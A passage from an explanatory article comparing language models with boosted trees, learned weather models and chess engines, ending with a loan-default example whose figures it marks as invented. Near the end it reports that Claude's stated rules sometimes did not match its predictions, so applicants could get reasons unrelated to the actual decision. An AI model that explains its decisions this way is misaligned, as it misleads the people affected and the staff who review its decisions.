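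These were small, cheap models from 2025, so the crossing point for a 2026 model could be later. But Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a much larger model, and it was also well behind. Column names also matter. *PHBench* (2026) used only anonymous numbers to predict which start-ups would raise money, and boosted trees did much better than language models. The same paper cites earlier medical research in which a language model beat boosted trees when the columns had informative descriptions.

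### Weather: learned models against physics

Traditional forecasts start with the current state of the atmosphere and use equations for air flow, heat and moisture to calculate what happens next. Learned models start from the same kind of data but use a neural network to predict the next state, typically six hours later. The program feeds each prediction back into the network to extend the forecast. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine, whereas a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

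Learned weather models often beat physics-based ones on average accuracy, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). Their performance in extreme weather is harder to assess, and the paper cites research that found they underestimated how often records are broken and by how much, especially for heat.

One likely reason is that developers train many of these models to minimise squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and 42°C would be a record. Forecasting 39°C gives a squared error of 9 either way, while forecasting 42°C gives an error of either 0 or 36, which averages 18. A model trained this way will therefore forecast 39°C and never predict the record. A probabilistic model avoids this by producing many possible forecasts, some at 36°C and some at 42°C. The paper found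 that such models beat physics-based ones on record heat.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the main physics-based model of ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. Although they produce only a single forecast, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative predictions of extremes, including record-breaking ones, in most settings.

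That is consistent with the earlier finding, because the comparison measures how much information a forecast contains after a statistical correction. If a model always forecasts heatwaves three degrees too low, a forecaster can add three degrees and get a good prediction, but someone who uses the raw forecast will underestimate the heat.

The choice of starting data can also favour one side. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) compares six learned models with the American physics-based forecast for 2022 to 2025. It starts the learned models from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that forecasters would not have had at the time, but uses the original starting data for the American forecast. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by starting three learned models and ECMWF's model from the same data on 708 occasions in 2022.

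The learned weather models still depend on physics, because they usually train on ERA5, a dataset that combines observations with a physics-based model. They are also single-purpose systems, so their success shows the strength of deep learning rather than of language models.

None of these comparisons includes a language model as a forecaster. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of forecasting, such as predicting electricity use from past figures. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes an experiment that removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The smaller systems that remained were at least as accurate and needed as little as a thousandth of the time to train and run. A language model can still explain a forecast or answer a farmer's questions about it, but there is little reason to expect it to make the forecast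 more accurate.

### When a language model uses a specialised tool

A spreadsheet assistant might answer a question about late payments by writing a short program that trains boosted trees. To the user, the language model appears to do well on tabular data, but the trees made the predictions. Rezaee suggests asking where the relevant calculation happens. The table simplifies the eight categories in Rezaee's review.

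| Arrangement | Example | What does the specialised calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Claude Opus 4.6 predicting from rows in a message | The language model |
| Language model writes a program | An assistant that writes code to train boosted trees | The program |
| Language model calls a tool | GPT-5.1 consulting Leela about a chess position | The tool |
| Specialised network feeds a language model | Queen | Mostly the specialised network |
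| No language model | GraphCast or CatBoost | The specialised system |

Queen connects a language model to Leela's specialised chess network. Novaknown reports that without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its test games. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained connections that let the language model use the network's internal results, leaving both parts unchanged. They then had Queen analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combine the analyses into one explanation, and learn from the result. Seven rounds of this raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697.

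Queen is still 290 points weaker than Leela's network alone, so Leela is the better choice for anyone who only wants good moves. Unlike Leela, however, Queen can explain a move in words. Other language models judged its explanations fluent and nearly as coherent as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but this did not test whether the explanations help people learn.

Access to a strong tool doesn't guarantee good use of it, because a model has to send it the right query and interpret the output correctly. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) gave several language models the same Leela engine and tested them on four groups of chess tasks other than playing games. GPT-5.1 averaged 40.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 36.1.

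Whether a test should allow tools depends on its purpose. Garnelo and Czarnecki banned tools because they wanted to know what Claude itself could do. A company choosing software should allow them, since its staff will have them. The company should also test the specialised part alone, because the language model may add cost and mistakes without improving the result, as in the forecasting systems Rezaee describes.

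### How to judge a new task

Before choosing a method, a buyer can define success, include a cheap specialised system in the comparison, measure costs and rare failures as well as average accuracy, and find out how easy the answers are to check. For example, suppose a lender has records of 20,000 past loans and wants to predict which applicants will default. All the results below are invented.

The lender first puts a price on mistakes. If a default costs $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $500, lending makes sense when the expected loss is smaller than the expected profit. With p as the probability of default, that means:

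p × 5,000 < (1 − p) × 500, or p < 9.1%

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. If 6% of borrowers default, a program that approves everyone is right 94% of the time but catches no defaults.

The lender then trains each method on older loans and tests it on the 5,000 most recent loans whose outcomes are known. Of these, 300 ended in default. The lender tests on later loans because economic conditions change, and a method that does well on a random sample of loans may do worse on next year's.

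| Method | Defaults approved | Good customers refused | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 300 | 0 | $1,500,000 |
| Language model alone | 150 | 900 | $1,200,000 |
| Boosted trees | 90 | 600 | $750,000 |
| Table model such as TabPFN | 85 | 590 | $720,000 |

The boosted trees are a cheap alternative and save the lender $450,000 more than the language model does. The language model would have looked like a success if the lender had compared it only with approving everyone.

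Running costs hardly matter in this case. The most accurate setting in Ding's experiment cost about 0.03 cents a row, or $1.55 for 5,000 applicants. Even at 28 cents each, the bill would be $1,400. But a company that sorts a billion messages a year would pay $200,000 at 0.02 cents a message, which could determine which system it chooses.

Rare failures could change the choice between the two leading methods. Suppose the lender also made 50 large loans, on which a default costs $100,000, and the boosted trees approve one that defaults while the table model approves two. The extra default would cost more than three times the table model's $30,000 advantage. But a difference of one loan could easily be luck, so the lender should test both methods on large loans from earlier years before deciding.

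The lender's predictions are harder to check than a mathematical proof, which Lean can confirm at once. The lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and will never find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. It therefore needs to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and to have staff review large or borderline applications.

A language model could still help by extracting facts from applicants' written explanations, such as whether someone has just changed jobs. The lender can add each fact as a new column and test whether it reduces the cost of mistakes. The lender should be more careful about using a language model to predict defaults and explain its own decisions. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that the rules Claude gave sometimes did not match its predictions, so a refused applicant could receive a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the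 refusal.

A new lender with only 30 past loans might do better with a language model until it has a few hundred. It can rerun the same test as its records grow or when a better model comes out.
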